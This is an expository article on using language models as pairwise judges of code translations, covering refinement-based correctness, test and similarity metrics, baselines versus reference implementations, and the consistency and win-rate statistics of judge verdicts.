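# Language models as judges of translated code: pairwise comparison against a baseline, with and without a reference implementation

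## Translated programs and the ways of scoring them

Code translation converts a program from one programming language into another while preserving what the program does. The original is the source program, and the output is the translation or, when it is being evaluated, the candidate. Programmers used to translate code by hand or with rule-based converters called transpilers, but large language models (LLMs) now do a growing share of this work. They produce code faster than people can review it, so scoring the translations has become a separate problem. One approach is to give a second language model, called the LLM judge, the source program and two translations, and ask it which translation is better. The verdicts over many programs measure how often a new translator beats an older one.

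### Why programs move between languages

COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, still runs much of banking, insurance and government. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 billion lines in live use on mainframes, while fewer and fewer people can maintain them. Moving off COBOL by hand is expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent more than 750 million US dollars and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java, according to *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026).

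The main motive for translating C is security. C leaves memory management to the programmer, and a mistake such as writing past the end of an array can let an attacker take control of the machine. Rust runs about as fast, and its compiler rejects most errors of this kind. Microsoft and Google trace roughly 70% of their critical security bugs to memory-unsafe languages such as C. *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure as a main reason for the interest in Rust. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme, TRACTOR, for translating C to Rust automatically.

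A translation that copies the original line by line loses much of the benefit of translating. Mainframe engineers call the result in Java "JOBOL", and Tadesse and colleagues describe transpiler output as "C written in Rust syntax", full of blocks marked `unsafe`, in which the compiler relaxes some of its checks. So a good translator has to preserve the old program's behaviour without keeping its coding style, and these two aims can conflict.

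### What it means to preserve behaviour

Take a C function that adds two unsigned integers, and the obvious Rust version of it:

```c
unsigned int add(unsigned int a, unsigned int b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

```rust
fn add(a: u32, b: u32) -> u32 {
    a + b
}
```

Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest 32-bit `unsigned int`, 4,294,967,295, gives 0. According to *RustyDL* (2026), which presents a logic for proving properties of Rust programs, a debug build in Rust panics (stops with an error) when such a sum overflows, while a release build omits the check and wraps. A Rust translation that uses `a + b` therefore matches the C whenever the sum fits into 32 bits, but in a debug build it crashes on every other input. The faithful translation is `a.wrapping_add(b)`. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found one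 such error in the released output of a translator called FLOURINE, where a multiplication that wraps in C panicked in the Rust.

With signed integers instead (`int` in C and `i32` in Rust), the two programs look just as similar, but the obvious translation is now correct. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the standard places no requirement on what the program does next. The Rust program may panic or wrap, and both outcomes are consistent with the C program.

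Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, state the general rule. A translation is correct if it refines the source program, which means that every behaviour of the translation is also a behaviour of the source:

Beh(translation) ⊆ Beh(source)

A program's behaviour is a record of its exchanges with its surroundings, together with the value it returns. Where the source allows several outcomes, the translation may produce just one of them, but it may not add a new one. Once a program runs into undefined behaviour, the definition counts every continuation as one of its behaviours, which is why the signed version of `add` passes.

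Kim and colleagues had AI agents write proofs of refinement and a proof checker verify them, which established refinement for translations of 486 of 519 small C programs. No method can do this for every pair of programs, since program equivalence is undecidable in general, and Froimovich and colleagues dismiss formal proof as impractical for COBOL and Java. Hassnain applies the rule by running the C and the Rust on the same inputs, comparing every output, and counting a difference only where the C shows no undefined behaviour. Bugs in the source also count as behaviour to reproduce. In one library the translation gave the right result where the original C did not, and Hassnain still recorded a defect because the C was the standard.

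### Three families of scores

**Test-based scoring** runs the candidate translation on chosen inputs and returns a pass if its outputs match the expected ones and a fail otherwise. It requires an environment in which the code compiles and runs. The source program can supply the expected outputs, and comparing the two programs' outputs on the same inputs is called differential testing. Kowalczuk and colleagues report computational accuracy, the share of translations that run without error and match the source program's outputs on the tests.

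A language model can produce a different program on each attempt, so evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem they generate n samples, with n at least k, count the c samples that pass, and then average this quantity over the problems:

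pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all failures. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the pass rate, c/n. Suppose one of four samples passes and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain no passing sample, so the estimate is 0.5. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives about 0.44 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

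**Similarity scoring** compares the text of the candidate with a reference implementation, a program in the target language that evaluators assume is correct. It doesn't involve running any code or use the source program. Scores usually range from 0 to 100. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation of human languages, counts how many of the candidate's sequences of one to four tokens also occur in the reference, and penalizes candidates shorter than the reference.

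Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted it to programs. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a match of single tokens in which keywords such as `int` and `return` weigh five times as much as other tokens;
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that the candidate contains;
- the share of its data-flow links, which record the variable each value comes from.

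One example in the CodeBLEU paper shows why the score includes data flow. A function that should return `y` returns `x`, which makes it wrong on almost any input, yet its BLEU is 95.47 and its syntax match is 100. Only the data-flow match reveals the error. In another example, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of one local variable, but its BLEU is 75.71 and its CodeBLEU, with equal weights, is 88.04. Both measures are only loosely related to correctness.

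**LLM judges** read the code, normally without running it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge as a model that takes one or more items to evaluate, a set of criteria and, optionally, a reference. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, often with an explanation. For a translation, the prompt also includes the source program, and its instructions determine the rest of the method.

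### Pointwise and pairwise judging

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output and either scores it or labels it correct or incorrect. Froimovich and colleagues describe IBM's evaluation system for COBOL-to-Java translation, which uses a single scale from 1 to 7 for both correctness and style, with correctness mattering more. A translation that makes no real attempt gets a 1. Scores from 3 to 5 are for translations with errors, and a higher score means the errors take a developer less effort to fix. Java that does the same as the COBOL gets a 6 if it is verbose or unidiomatic and a 7 if it is concise and natural.

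In pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and names the better one, or declares a tie where the prompt allows it. A minimal prompt for translation needs little more than this:

```
Here is a C program and two translations of it into Rust.
Decide which translation better preserves the behaviour
of the C program. Answer with one word: A, B or tie.
```

C program: {source program}
Translation A: {first translation}
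Translation B: {second translation}
```

The prompt's second sentence sets the whole standard of judgement. Replacing "better preserves the behaviour of the C program" with "is the better Rust code" may well reverse the verdict on the same two programs. The prompt is also reference-free, since it contains no trusted Rust translation. Adding one in a fourth slot would make it reference-based.

Prompts used in practice are longer. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had their plain pairwise judge compare the two responses on each of two aspects, one being readability and idiomatic usage, before deciding overall. They showed it every pair in both orders. The IBM prompt includes an instruction to ignore COBOL's EXIT statement and any TODO comments, because human reviewers had seen false reports of errors there in earlier verdicts.

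Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring for chatbots, along with a third format in which the judge also gets a reference solution. They noted that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and ten systems already make 45 pairs. Comparing every new system with one fixed opponent avoids that growth, but all the results then depend on the choice of opponent.

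### Source program, reference implementation and baseline

That fixed opponent is the baseline, a competing output of unknown correctness with which the judge compares the candidate. It is easy to confuse with a reference implementation, because both are programs in the target language and both appear beside the candidate in the prompt. In the unsigned `add` example, the C function is the source program. The reference implementation could be a Rust version with `wrapping_add` that an expert has written and checked, and the baseline could be a version with a bare `a + b` that last year's translator might have produced. A candidate that differs from the reference on some input is suspect, but one that differs from this baseline may be handling overflow correctly.

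Baselines, even certified ones, are often wrong. Hassnain re-tested the published output of eleven C-to-Rust translators and found defective translations from every one. In one case, the C program computes the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), which is 15 for n = 3, but the Rust translation sums a series equal to n² and returns 9. The translator's own records list that translation as having passed two separate checks. A candidate that beats such a baseline may be correct or only less wrong, and we can't determine which from the verdict alone.

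A reference implementation can also mislead a judge. Wang and colleagues drew their translation tasks from a dataset of solutions to the same exercises in different languages, collected from the website Rosetta Code. They observed that the reference answers kept the core function of the original but could differ noticeably in their exact behaviour. Such a reference solves the exercise but doesn't faithfully translate the source program, so a judge that relies on it may penalise a faithful translation.

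Even without a reference implementation, the judge of a translation has a standard to work from, because the source program is in the prompt. When a model writes code from an English description, the description leaves some cases open, such as what to do with an empty list or a negative number. A source program specifies the behaviour in all such cases, except where that behaviour is undefined or varies with the compiler and the machine. It doesn't specify the style of the translation. The judge still has to work out what the source program implies by reading it, which for the `add` function means knowing how two languages treat overflow. How often judges get such things right is an empirical question.

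### Why people turn to judges

The first reason is that tests are missing. The dataset that Wang and colleagues used scores its translations by text similarity, because scoring by execution would have required its makers to write unit tests and set up environments to run them in.

Translated code can be hard to run even when tests exist. IBM's system translates COBOL one paragraph at a time, and each paragraph becomes a Java method that cannot run alone. Froimovich and colleagues considered building a test environment for every method, but this takes too much labour. They also considered testing whole programs, but these mostly fail. If each of ten paragraphs has a 90% chance of being right, the complete program has a chance of about 35%. Running the code also requires a mainframe with the right middleware. When they wrote the paper, dynamic testing had given them the lowest return of all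 their techniques. Expert reviewers could replace it, but they could not review enough code for frequent regression runs.

Tests do not measure some qualities of translated code. Tadesse and colleagues translated 300 C programs into Rust, once from the code and once from a model-written description of its behaviour. Translation from code reached the highest test pass rate, 98.6%, and often mirrored the structure of the C. Translation from descriptions cut the number of `unsafe` blocks about sixfold and style warnings by a factor of 2.4, but its best pass rate was 95.3%, even with descriptions that the researchers had checked against tests and refined. A ranking by tests alone would place translation from code first and leave out these improvements. The researchers measured them with static analysis tools, so a model judge is not the only way to assess them. For readability in a broader sense,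 the alternative to a judge is usually a human reader.

He and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2025 and found 42 studies that use LLM judges in software engineering: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. Of these, 27 cover generated code and two cover translated code, including one by Wang and colleagues. Most of what researchers know about judges of code therefore comes from code generation, where the judge works from an English description and has no source program to settle doubtful cases.

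## What it means for one translation to be better than another

When a judge prefers translation A to translation B, the verdict can mean that A behaves more like the source program, that A is better code in the target language, or that developers would choose A if they saw both. Better code may be more idiomatic (closer to how experienced programmers write that language), more readable, safer or easier to maintain. Researchers compare behaviour by running the programs, assess code quality with static analysis or expert review, and measure preferences by recording people's choices. A pair is hard to judge when these criteria favour different translations.

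### A pair that divides the three meanings

This C function looks for the largest number in an array:

```c
int largest(const int *xs, size_t n) {
    int best = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (xs[i] > best) best = xs[i];
    return best;
}
```

Translation A is idiomatic Rust:

```rust
fn largest(xs: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    xs.iter().copied().max().unwrap_or(0)
}
```

Translation B copies the C line by line:

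```rust
unsafe fn largest(xs: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut best: i32 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < n {
        if *xs.add(i) > best { best = *xs.add(i); }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return best;
}
```

A returns the largest element, or 0 if the array is empty. This matches the C except when a non-empty array has only negative elements. For an array holding −3 and −1, the C returns 0, because `best` starts at 0 and no element exceeds it. B also returns 0, but A returns −1.

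B is better on behaviour, because for some arrays A produces a result that the C never produces. Under the refinement rule that makes A incorrect, even if such arrays are rare and the C's answer looks like a bug. But A is better as Rust code, because its argument carries its own length, so the function can't read past the end of the array. B relies on the caller for `n`, and a wrong value can make it read memory outside the array, which is the kind of mistake people leave C to avoid.

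Which translation a developer would choose depends on their situation and on whether they notice the difference. Someone replacing a single function in a live system needs B, because other code may rely on that 0. Someone who will maintain the Rust for ten years might choose A and append `.max(0)` to make it faithful. Others might leave A as it is and consider the changed behavior a bug fix.

Mistakes like A's happen in practice. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a C routine that reverses the bytes of a number. The paper's translator, Rustine, first translated it into two neat library calls, `to_be_bytes` and `from_be_bytes`, which cancel each other out. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler problem with a library that stores text in fixed-length arrays padded with zero bytes. The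 natural Rust conversion can leave the padding in the string, and later comparisons give wrong results.

If a judge is asked only which translation of `largest` is better and answers A, it may have missed the negative arrays, noticed them but given them little weight, or treated the C code's result as a bug to correct. Only the first is a failure to understand the code, and we can't tell from the answer which one occurred. Asking only about correctness reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that judges sometimes rejected correct generated code because of its non-functional qualities.

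A prompt can prevent much of this by fixing the order in which the criteria count:

```
Does each translation behave like the C program on every
input for which the C program has defined behaviour?
If only one does, choose it.
If both do, choose the one that is better Rust.
If neither does, answer "neither".
```

Under this prompt, the right answer for `largest` is B. Human evaluators also rank their criteria. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates translators for DARPA's TRACTOR programme, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists the evaluation criteria in approximate order of importance: functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity. IBM's scale for COBOL translations also puts correctness before style.

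The phrase "behaves like the C program" also needs a definition. The prompt above excludes inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. Okhravi and colleagues instead expect the Rust to reproduce the compiled C program's output even where that output results from undefined behaviour, though their automated scoring currently skips test inputs known to trigger it. A Rust version of signed `add` that panics on overflow is therefore correct under the refinement rule, but wrong under the TRACTOR definition if the compiled C wraps.

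### Pairs where both are correct or both are wrong

In the `largest` example exactly one translation is correct. There are four possible combinations, and a win for the candidate means something different in each:

| Candidate | Baseline | Right answer on behaviour | What may lie behind a win for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | candidate | The judge found the fault, or simply liked the candidate's style |
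| wrong | correct | baseline | The judge missed the fault, or ranked something else above it |
| correct | correct | tie | Code quality, taste or chance |
| wrong | wrong | tie, unless the prompt defines "less wrong" | Fewer failures, milder failures, easier repair or style |

As translators improve, pairs in which both translations are correct soon become the majority. Suppose the candidate is right on 90% of programs and the baseline on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 72% of programs, both are wrong on 2%, and exactly one is right on 26%. A judge that has to name a winner every time therefore decides 74% of the comparisons on something other than correctness. Those verdicts may be useful as evidence about quality, but they don't show which translator makes fewer mistakes.

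When both translations are wrong, "better" needs yet another definition. A could be compared, for example, with a version of `largest` that handles negative numbers properly but panics on an empty array. How often each one fails depends on the data, but the one that fails less often may do more harm, because a crash is visible and a wrong number may not be. Okhravi and colleagues, discussing how translators should handle undefined behaviour, say that silently changing what a function does is the worst option. By that standard, the version that panics is less bad. Both faults take a few characters to fix, so a judge ranking by repair effort would call it a tie, though neither version is fit to use as it stands.

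### Measuring good Rust apart from correct Rust

Research on C-to-Rust translation usually reports quality separately from test results, and mostly measures it by counting. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis*, use three counts:

- the number of alerts from Clippy, the standard Rust linter, which checks code against hundreds of rules about style and common mistakes;
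- the share of a program's tokens that lie inside `unsafe` blocks or functions;
- the share of translated programs with no `unsafe` code at all.

SACTOR first translates C into C-like Rust and then rewrites that as idiomatic Rust. On two sets of 100 C programs, with GPT-4o as the model, the C-like versions passed the tests for 83% and 90% of the programs, and the idiomatic versions for 78% and 84%. None of the successful idiomatic versions contained `unsafe` code, while nearly all the C-like ones did. C2Rust, a rule-based transpiler, passed the tests for every program, but all its translations contained `unsafe` code. The idiomatic step lowered SACTOR's measured correctness by five or six percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the testing, because the C tests can call an idiomatic function only through an extra layer of generated code.

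Raw warning counts favour short programs, and warnings per line of Rust favour padded ones. Dehghan and colleagues correct for padding by multiplying the warning rate by the growth in program size:

idiom score = (lines of Rust / lines of C) × Clippy warnings per 1,000 lines of Rust

The lines of Rust cancel out of the formula, so the score is the number of warnings per 1,000 lines of C, and lower is better. For a C program of 1,000 lines, a translation of the same length with 20 warnings scores 20. A 3,000-line translation with 30 warnings scores 30, even though it has only 10 warnings per 1,000 lines of Rust. Tadesse and colleagues divide by the lines of C directly in their comparison of translation from code and from descriptions.

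Wang, Gu and colleagues adopt this penalty in their evaluation of TRAIL, a translator that learns from its failures. These are some of their results on 100 C projects, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model for all but C2Rust:

| Translator | Projects passing all tests | Functions without `unsafe` blocks | Idiom penalty | Projects passing Clippy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 98% | 0.13% | 49.06 | 98 |
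| Direct prompting | 24% | 99.66% | 11.98 | 34 |
| TRAIL | 69% | 96.63% | 3.95 | 88 |

The ranking of the three translators depends on which column is used. C2Rust is far ahead on tests but far behind on safety and idiom. Direct prompting gives the safest code by this count, but only 32% of its projects compile. Ranking the translators overall requires deciding how many failed projects a given gain in safety is worth.

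The last column shows how a quality measure can mislead, since C2Rust has the most projects that pass Clippy and by far the worst idiom penalty of the three. This is possibly because C2Rust's default settings suppress Clippy warnings, which Dehghan and colleagues had to undo in their comparison. They also found that many Clippy rules apply only to code already close to idiomatic. In one example, Clippy accepts an unsafe copy through raw pointers but flags a safe loop that does the same job, because a neater library call exists. They advise against judging idiomaticity by Clippy alone.

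Counts of `unsafe` also miss some problems. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) shows a function that still reads memory through a pointer supplied by the caller, even though a translator removed its `unsafe` label. Removing the label lowers the count, but the danger remains and callers are no longer warned of it. Okhravi and colleagues saw one team deliver a safe function together with an unsafe wrapper that reimplemented the whole function instead of calling it.

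A model that reads the code may catch such cases. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for problems in Rust versions of seven standard Unix utilities and sort the problems into 18 categories. Three of the versions came from automatic translators and one from human programmers. Clippy reported nothing under thread safety, error handling or the risk of panics, while GPT-4o reported many problems in all three categories. A translator based directly on a language model differed significantly from C2Rust in GPT-4o's warnings (p = 0.036) but not in Clippy's (p = 0.103). GPT-4o also invented categories outside the 18, and the researchers treat warnings as signs of possible risk, not proven defects.

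The evidence that language models can rate readability is weaker. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a benchmark on which their readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older static model reached 0.31 for Java.

Mixing correctness and quality can do harm, because evidence from code generation suggests that neatness is a poor clue to correctness for a judge to use. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.075 between quality and correctness across 340 solutions to C# tasks. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), the model with the best structural quality score solved only 0.7% of the tasks, the lowest share of any model, since simple and tidy code can still do the wrong thing.

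### What developers choose

Preference can be measured directly by showing developers two pieces of code and recording which one they choose. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used a framework called TRACE to test how well judges predict such choices. They took 500 pairs from each of three kinds of coding work, and none of the data came from a translation benchmark. In code completion, an editor offers two ways to fill a gap and the developer inserts one. In instructed editing, the developer marks some code, describes a change and picks one of two edits. In chat, the user picks the better of two answers to a programming request.

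The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four models trained for judging, and two reward models, which score each output separately. The prompts for completion and chat listed "relevance, accuracy, and style" as criteria without ranking them. The criterion in the prompt for edits was quality in general.

Every judge saw every pair in both orders, and the study reports two accuracies. The higher one covers only the pairs on which the judge picked the same output both times, and it is the basis for the headline result that the best judges are 6 to 18 points above chance. The paper calls the lower one overall accuracy but doesn't say how it treats verdicts that change with the order. It probably counts them all as errors, which would explain why one judge scores only 19% in chat when random guessing should give 50%. The arithmetic supports this,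 since 19% of 500 pairs is 95, and 95 correct out of 149 gives the same judge's higher accuracy of 63.76%, which means the judge picked the same output both times on only 149 of the 500 pairs.

The same calculation yields whole numbers for the best judge in each setting:

| Setting | Best judge | Accuracy on order-consistent pairs | Number of such pairs | Accuracy on all 500 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
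| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 408 | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 285 | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 181 | 24.4% | 70.0% |

Atla Selene 1 has the highest score in chat, 67.4%, but that score covers barely a third of the pairs, so it isn't comparable with the score of a judge that answered consistently on most of them. For edits, the margin of error on 285 pairs is about 6 points, and the best judge is barely above chance even before allowing for its being the best of 13. Chance is different for the lower accuracy, which counts order-dependent verdicts as errors. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always names the first output scores 0.

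The last column shows how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original developer. Each setting had 30 pairs, and the majority agreed on 25, 20 and 21 of them. For edits, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 81%, which includes both chance and the best judge's accuracy. Mittal and colleagues report that humans lead the best judge by 22.5 points for completion, 15.9 for edits and 12.4 for chat, though their own table implies 19.7 for edits. The reported leads use the judges' lower accuracy figures. Against the order-consistent figures, the leads shrink to about 15, 11 and 3 points. People may well predict developers' choices better than the judges do, but 30 pairs per setting are too few to establish by how much.

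To find out why judges and developers differ, the researchers drew up criteria for each setting, partly with a model and partly from annotators' comments. Another model then marked which output in each pair did better on each criterion. From these marks they fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights. Eight criteria had significantly different weights when they pooled the judges. Their discussion covers five of these:

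| Setting | Criterion | Weight judges give it, compared with developers | Code that does well on it | Code that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | less | `user_count = len(users)` | `uc = len(u)` |
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | more | `if x > 0: handle(x)` | `if x < 0: handle(x)` |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | less | `active_users = len(u)`, with a comment | `a = len(u)` |
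| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | more | a check with a comment explaining it | `do_thing(x)` |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | less | `use_btree_index(keys)` | `store_list(keys)` |

Individual judges can differ from the pooled pattern. For edits, Skywork Critic gave clarity more weight than developers did. A completion task about runs of stock prices shows the usual pattern, in which judges give clarity less weight than developers do. The developer chose the version that wrote out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with a stable preference chose the one that left it out.

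### When disagreement with developers is an error

Developers' choices are the right standard for a judge meant to predict what developers would choose. On whether a translation preserves behaviour, their choices are only opinions, since people pick a completion in the middle of other work, usually without testing both options. A judge that prefers translation B of `largest` may be right even if most developers disagree, and a judge that picks A along with them may have missed the same arrays they did. Labels for correctness have to come from running the programs or from proof.

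TRACE counts it as misalignment when a judge gives functional alignment more weight than developers do, but a user who cares about correctness would want this from a judge of translations. The extra weight doesn't show that the judges are good at recognising correct code, because a model assigned the marks for functional alignment by reading the code, without running it. In the stock-price task, the model marked a completion down for adding the starting case and departing from the minimal pattern.

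The standard for readability and similar qualities is a human rating, and people often disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a dataset in which nine students rated the readability of 124 Java snippets. Agreement among the students was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When raters agree this little, a judge's score can differ from the median rating and still be one that several raters would accept. The researchers therefore compared each judge with a human rater, by setting one rater aside and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the others.

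Even on this fairer test, the best judges from earlier studies of readability, code summaries and commit messages scored below the human raters overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better, so the use of older models doesn't fully explain the gap. The same comparison is needed for ratings of translated code, such as those Wang and colleagues collected, whenever the raters judge more than behaviour.

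## From pairwise verdicts to a win rate against a baseline

Once the prompt defines "better", a judge can compare a new translator with the baseline on each program, and combining the verdicts gives a win rate. This rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Some verdicts change with the order of the two translations or from one run to the next. Others are consistently wrong, and adding more programs doesn't correct them.

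### The procedure

Suppose a team has 400 C programs, a new C-to-Rust translator, and last year's translator as the baseline.

1. Fix the baseline. Save its translation of every program, and keep the judge model and the prompt unchanged, so that later candidates face the same opponent under the same conditions.
2. Show the judge each pair twice, once with the candidate's translation first and once with the baseline's first.
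3. Where verdicts vary between runs, repeat each order several times and take the most common verdict for that order.
4. Count a win for the candidate only if it wins in both orders, and a loss only if the baseline wins in both. Treat everything else as a tie.
5. Compute the win rate and its confidence interval.

The swap rule in step 4 comes from Zheng and colleagues, who call it the conservative option. They also describe an alternative that needs only one call per pair, with the order chosen at random. Over a large set, this favours neither side, but the order may still determine any single verdict.

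The win rate counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / n

Each program scores 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, so 200 wins, 96 ties and 104 losses give a win rate of (200 + 48)/400 = 0.62. The 95% interval is the win rate ± 1.96 × d/√n, where d is the standard deviation of the n = 400 scores. Here d is about 0.42, so the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.66. If the judge had named a winner every time, with 248 wins and 152 losses, the win rate would be the same but the interval would be slightly wider, from 0.57 to 0.67.

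In these formulas, n is the number of programs, not judge calls. Judging each of 400 pairs ten times gives steadier verdicts, but n is still 400. The interval also assumes that the programs are independent. If all 400 functions come from three libraries, they have similar coding styles and probably similar translation errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates.

A tie under the swap rule can come from two "tie" verdicts or from two contradictory verdicts, and the formula treats both cases alike. Suppose the candidate is better on every program, but the judge picks it in both orders on only 60% of them and gives contradictory verdicts on the rest. The win rate is then 0.8 instead of 1. Reporting wins, losses, declared ties and contradictions separately helps readers distinguish these cases.

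### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

Swap consistency is how often the judge prefers the same output after the two outputs swap places in the prompt. Repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict when given an identical prompt again. Judge accuracy is how often its verdict matches a trusted label, such as a test result. Only accuracy requires labels, so the other two are easier to measure, but they may not be reliable substitutes for it.

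The two translations of `largest` show why they may not. Translation A is tidy but wrong for arrays of negative numbers, and translation B is clumsy but faithful, so B is the right answer on behaviour. Here are three imaginary judges, each of which sees the pair four times:

| Judge | A first, run 1 | A first, run 2 | B first, run 1 | B first, run 2 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the tidier code | A | A | A | A | 0 of 4 |
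| Always picks the first translation | A | A | B | B | 2 of 4 |
| Usually notices the negative arrays | B | A | B | B | 3 of 4 |

The most accurate of the three judges is also the least repeatable. The judge that favors tidy code has perfect swap consistency and perfect repeatability but is wrong every time, and the swap rule accepts its verdict as a clear win for A. The rule does turn the verdicts of the judge that always picks the first translation into a tie.

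Zheng and colleagues measured swap consistency on deliberately difficult pairs, each made up of two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of them and Claude-v1 on 24%. Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy and left the examples out of their main experiments.

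More recent models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 general questions and had 13 models compare them in pairs, in both orders. In the harder half of the test, all six answers came from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in the study, did not keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of these cases. Human annotators were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

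Feng and colleagues also found that the models' inconsistency scores tracked their results on two human-labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. A team without labels can therefore reasonably use consistency to choose between judge models, but it is a poor way to validate the chosen judge, because a correlation across models doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, such as overrating tidy code.

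### How much verdicts change between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The 29 tasks were general, and three involved coding. A task's flip rate is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of tasks produced most of the flips. For each judge, eight tasks had flip rates above 20%. One reasoning task reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also answer "tie".

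The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If 20% of trials go against the majority and only two verdicts are possible, that chance is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

These figures don't measure repeatability alone, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials and caused some of the flips. The pairs were also unusually close, with both answers averaging more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. The flip rates on coding tasks were 39% and 22%, but three tasks are too few to show that code is harder to judge than other material.

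Much of the variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Lowering it to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The majority verdict also changed in 5 of 20 cases when Yagubyan rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning.

The first few extra votes help the most. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 trials to reach 90%. The paper describes the remaining mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but it compares each result only with the same judge's own majority, so a judge that always picks the tidier code would score 100% from the first trial.

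For estimating a win rate, judging new programs is usually more useful than repeating old comparisons, because 400 more programs reduce the sampling error and a second run on the old ones mostly doesn't. Repeats are worth running when the set of programs is small and fixed, or when someone will act on individual verdicts.

### Verdicts that contradict one another

A judge can be consistent on each pair and still give verdicts that contradict each other across pairs. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such contradictions on questions from two chatbot benchmarks, using the swap rule.

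On a 5-point scale, pointwise scores conflicted with the same judge's pairwise verdicts for 28% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 23% with Llama-3.1-70B. These conflicts include pairs that received equal scores but had a winner in the pairwise comparison, which a coarse scale makes likely. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, reduced the conflicts to 23% and 15%, respectively.

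They then looked for verdicts that violate transitivity. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a tie contradiction, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Among sets of four answers, 11.7% contained at least one violation with GPT-4o as the judge and 7.2% with Llama-3.1-70B. For sets of five, the figures were 24.3% and 15.2%.

Most of the violations were tie contradictions, which are less worrying than cycles. If a judge detects only differences above a certain size, and A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, it may rate both pairs as ties but still prefer A to C, because that gap is larger. These verdicts are consistent, since a tie means only that the judge detected no difference.

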